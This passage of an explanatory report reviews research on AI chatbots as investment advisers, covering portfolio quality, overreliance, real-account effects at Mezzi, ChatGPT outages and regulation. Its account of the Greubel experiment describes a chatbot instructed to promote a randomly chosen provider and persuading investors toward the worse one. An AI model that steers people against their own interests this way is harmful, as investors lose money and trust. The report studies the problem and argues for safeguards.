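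Larger general models did better than smaller models and models with extra training. Some models favoured the investor's home country, as human investors do. Unlike the Georgia study, this one found no evidence of gender discrimination, which occurs in human advice. The returns are weaker evidence than the suitability results because look-ahead bias may have inflated the returns.

In *Biased echoes* (2025), Winder, Hildebrand and Hartmann asked ChatGPT 3.5 and early versions of Copilot and Gemini how to invest $10,000. Their prompts described investors of three ages and three attitudes to risk, and they repeated each prompt ten times. Compared with a Vanguard fund that holds shares from around the world, the recommended portfolios were more concentrated in American companies and in particular industries. They also followed recent trends more, relied more on active management and had higher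 fees.

The models Winder and colleagues used are now old, but the benchmark probably matters as well. A world index fund has low fees and no home bias, so it's a harder standard to meet than a typical professional portfolio. Both studies could be right if the models' advice was about as good as a professional's but neither matched a cheap index fund.

Choukhmane and colleagues compared newer models with life cycle theory, which describes how people should save and invest as their income changes with age. Following GPT-5.2's advice would have moved people towards diversified share funds, larger savings buffers and fewer shares as they got older. MIT Sloan reports that the models were worse at adjusting to unemployment and let portfolios drift instead of rebalancing them. If a saver puts 60% in shares and 40% in bonds, and the shares double while the bonds stay flat, the portfolio becomes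 75% shares, which is riskier than the saver chose. More structured prompts improved the advice, but the models still often recommended too little rebalancing.

### Whether people follow advice too readily

According to Li and colleagues, a 2024 experiment by Klingbeil, Grützner and Schreck found that people often followed AI advice that contradicted human judgement, and made worse investment decisions as a result. Following such advice is overreliance when the investor has the better evidence, but an investor who is only guessing should defer to a better forecaster.

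*AI Appreciation and Financial Advice* (Merkle, 2025) reports three experiments with 1,176 people that compared advice from ChatGPT with advice from a financial professional. Participants followed ChatGPT's recommendations more often and were more satisfied with them, but when they could choose their adviser, most chose the professional. People may therefore rely on a chatbot more than they expect to, and surveys of trust in AI could understate its influence.

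Greubel and colleagues tested what happens when the adviser has something to sell. They recruited 3,700 people, of whom 2,300 acted as investors. Each investor first decided how much of a fixed income to put into an index fund in each of six periods, then chose between two providers whose funds tracked the same index. Provider A charged 2 units per payment and 9% of the final value, while Provider B charged 6 units per payment and 3% of the final value.

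Which provider is better depends only on the size of the payments, because growth in the index multiplies what remains after fees by the same amount for both. With payments of 45, (45 − 2) × 0.91 = 39.1 remains with provider A and (45 − 6) × 0.97 = 37.8 with provider B. With payments of 100, 89.2 remains with A and 91.2 with B. The two are equal at payments of about 66.7.

Some investors chose without advice, while others exchanged messages with a chatbot or a human adviser. The chatbot ran on GPT-5 mini, which had picked the better provider in 99% of neutral test questions. The researchers told it to promote a randomly chosen provider. The human advisers were other participants, who earned £2.50 if the investor chose the provider they were promoting.

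| Source of advice | Right choices when promoting the better provider | Right choices when promoting the worse provider |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral chatbot | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Bank's chatbot | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Human adviser | 80.1% | 48.8% |

Without advice, 63.7% of investors chose the better provider. The neutral chatbot was about as likely to promote the worse provider as the better one, and about 61% of its users chose correctly overall. The benefit of its good advice and the harm of its bad advice nearly cancelled out, so investors did no better with it than without a chatbot.

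Investors who used the bank's chatbot knew that another participant, representing the bank, would receive a bonus depending on which provider they chose. This disclosure made no significant difference, but the researchers didn't tell investors which choice would earn the bonus. A more specific disclosure, such as "We earn more if you choose provider B", might have made them more careful, though Greubel and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Salvi and others in which explicit labels on sponsored products did not significantly reduce a chatbot's influence.

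The experiment also gave investors little reason to spend time checking the advice, because under its rules choosing the worse provider cost them less than ten pence on average. People may be more careful with their life savings, but the fees on real funds are also easy to overlook, and their cost grows over decades.

It is less clear why the chatbot was more persuasive than people. Both used similar arguments, exchanged similar numbers of messages and made clear recommendations about equally often. GPT-5 mini rated the conversations for persuasiveness on a nine-point scale, giving the chatbot an average of 6.2 and the human advisers 4.7, according to Evidence Investor's *When AI financial advice misleads by design* (2026). These ratings accounted for much of the difference in influence, but GPT-5 mini had partly written the conversations and may rate its own style more highly. A smaller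 group of advisers, participants who said they worked in financial advice, came closer to the chatbot but didn't match it.

### What happened in real accounts

Baldinger's study covers people investing their own money. Mezzi, an American wealth management platform, introduced an assistant based on ChatGPT and Gemini in November 2024. Mezzi gave Baldinger anonymised records linking customers' questions and the assistant's answers to the customers' trades and holdings.

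Customers began using the assistant at different times, so Baldinger could use a staggered difference-in-differences design, comparing changes in the investments of those who had started with changes among those who had not. After adoption, the share of new purchases going to index funds rather than individual stocks rose by 7.6 percentage points, about 23% above its earlier average. *Your Portfolio on AI* (Gupta, 2026) reports that the two groups had followed similar trends beforehand and that the effect was still there nine months later. Gupta supervises Baldinger's doctoral research.

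Adopters' expected returns also improved. Baldinger measured return loss, the expected return that investors give up by holding a poorly diversified portfolio instead of a diversified one with the same risk. Someone who owns only Marlow and two other pump makers, for example, bears the risk of a slump in pump sales, which investors can avoid by owning many kinds of company. Adoption reduced return loss by an average of 0.43 percentage points a year, or $430 on a $100,000 portfolio, and by 1.01 points, or $1,010, for the least diversified investors. These are estimates of expected returns. Actual returns over so short a period would depend mostly on how the market moved.

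Most of the assistant's fund recommendations went to customers who hadn't asked about buying one. Gupta reports that customers asked about buying a fund in 3.5% of prompts, while the assistant recommended one in 18% of its answers. Customers acted within ten trading days on 36% of the answers that contained a recommendation to buy. Some would have bought the same thing anyway, so that figure overstates the assistant's influence.

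A change at Mezzi provides better evidence that the answers influence investors. In December 2025 the company rewrote the instructions its model receives with every question to encourage it to name specific investments, and reversed the change the next month. The share of answers that explicitly recommended buying rose from 18% to 33%, then fell to 6%. The share of purchases going to funds rose by 8 percentage points, then fell by 8. Customers didn't choose the timing, so changes in their own interests probably don't explain the shifts.

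The result is good for these customers, but it also shows how much power the company has over their money. A few lines of instructions changed what they bought, as in the experiment by Greubel and colleagues, and this time the instructions favoured cheap, diversified funds. A company that earned commission on expensive funds might steer its customers towards those instead. Mezzi's customers had also chosen to join a wealth management platform and let it see all their accounts. Baldinger found that they were more likely to follow advice that referred to their own holdings, so a chatbot that knows nothing about someone's portfolio may have less effect.

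Many people receiving the same advice could also create a risk for markets. Vanguard's VTI, a fund that holds shares across the whole American market, received 54% of the assistant's recommendations, though it has only 16% of the assets in its category. This does its buyers little harm because the fund is well diversified within the United States, but similar agreement about a single company could push its share price far from its value. *When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (Xiaoxue He, 2026) describes such herding among retail investors as largely unexplored compared with the evidence that AI makes their trading better informed.

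### When ChatGPT was unavailable

Some of the evidence that investors rely on ChatGPT comes from its outages. ChatGPT sometimes stops working for reasons unrelated to the companies whose shares people are trading, so if trading changes during an outage, ChatGPT was probably influencing it.

*ChatGPT can level the playing field for retail investors* (Koziatek, 2025) describes a study by Xiumin Martin of Washington University in St. Louis and colleagues. The study found that after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, retail investors' trades around earnings calls became more like those of large institutions. The trades also tended to match ChatGPT's reading of the calls, and this link almost disappeared during ChatGPT outages.

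Li and colleagues report that a 2025 study by Cheng, Lin and Zhao found that bid-ask spreads (the gaps between dealers' buying and selling prices) narrowed during ChatGPT outages. Dealers widen these spreads when they fear that their customers know more than they do, so narrower ones suggest that some ChatGPT users had been trading on better information. Li and colleagues contrast this with Martin's finding that AI narrows the gap between retail investors and institutions. Both could happen if ChatGPT helps some retail investors catch up with institutions and gives its more skilled users an advantage over everyone else. Neither study's result on outages shows that retail investors earned more.

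A longer interruption came in spring 2023, when Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks. Bertomeu, Lin, Liu and Ni studied the ban's effect on information processing. Li and colleagues cite their study among the evidence that LLMs make financial information easier for both professionals and others to process. Some Italians got around the ban with software that hid their location, so such comparisons probably understate the effect of losing ChatGPT completely.

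### What regulators ask, and who answers for an error

In March 2024 the SEC penalised two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, for false and misleading claims about their use of AI. Delphia paid $225,000 and Global Predictions, which had advertised "expert AI-driven forecasts", paid $175,000. According to Li and colleagues, neither firm had a working AI model, yet investors acted on their recommendations. An adviser who honestly describes a model that makes bad forecasts has not committed the same offence.

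For firms that use AI, regulators have mostly applied existing rules. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers, reminded them in June 2024 that its rules cover generative AI like any other technology, including tools bought from outside suppliers. Brokers must supervise how they use a model and consider its accuracy and reliability. The European Securities and Markets Authority said in May 2024 that a firm's management remains responsible for its decisions whether people or AI tools make them. It also warned that staff might use public chatbots without their managers' knowledge.

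The CFA Institute puts a similar duty on its individual members, who must have a reasonable basis, supported by research, for any recommendation. An analyst who copies a margin from a chatbot without checking it would struggle to meet that standard, however accurate the chatbot is on average.

Having a person review the advice is a common safeguard. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (2025) tested it with a large European savings bank, where customers received investment advice either from AI alone or from AI with a human banker who had the final say. The banker's involvement did not make the advice worse, and Greubel and colleagues cite the study as evidence that it can make customers more willing to follow the advice. That helps customers when the advice is good, but a reviewer who misses an error may only make them trust bad advice more.

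Rules on conflicts of interest are weaker. In 2023 the SEC proposed requiring brokers and advisers to eliminate or neutralise certain conflicts in the technology they use with investors, but it withdrew the proposal in June 2025. Herweg argued in a University of Bayreuth (2026) press release that transparency is not enough, and that providers should have to keep AI advice aligned with customers' interests and have it monitored and audited. The experiment with the bank's chatbot supports this, since disclosing the conflict did not protect the investors.

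Responsibility for an error depends on where the investor got the answer. Suppose a broker's AI assistant reads the wrong column of Marlow's accounts and tells a client that profit held steady. The broker is responsible to the client and the regulator, even if another company built the model, and can try to recover the cost from that company under their contract. If the client gets the same answer from ChatGPT at home, the client will usually bear the loss. OpenAI warns in its terms of use that people should not treat the output as a substitute for professional advice. In Britain, customers can complain about an authorised firm's advice to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which can order compensation, but the service generally doesn't cover complaints about general-purpose chatbots.
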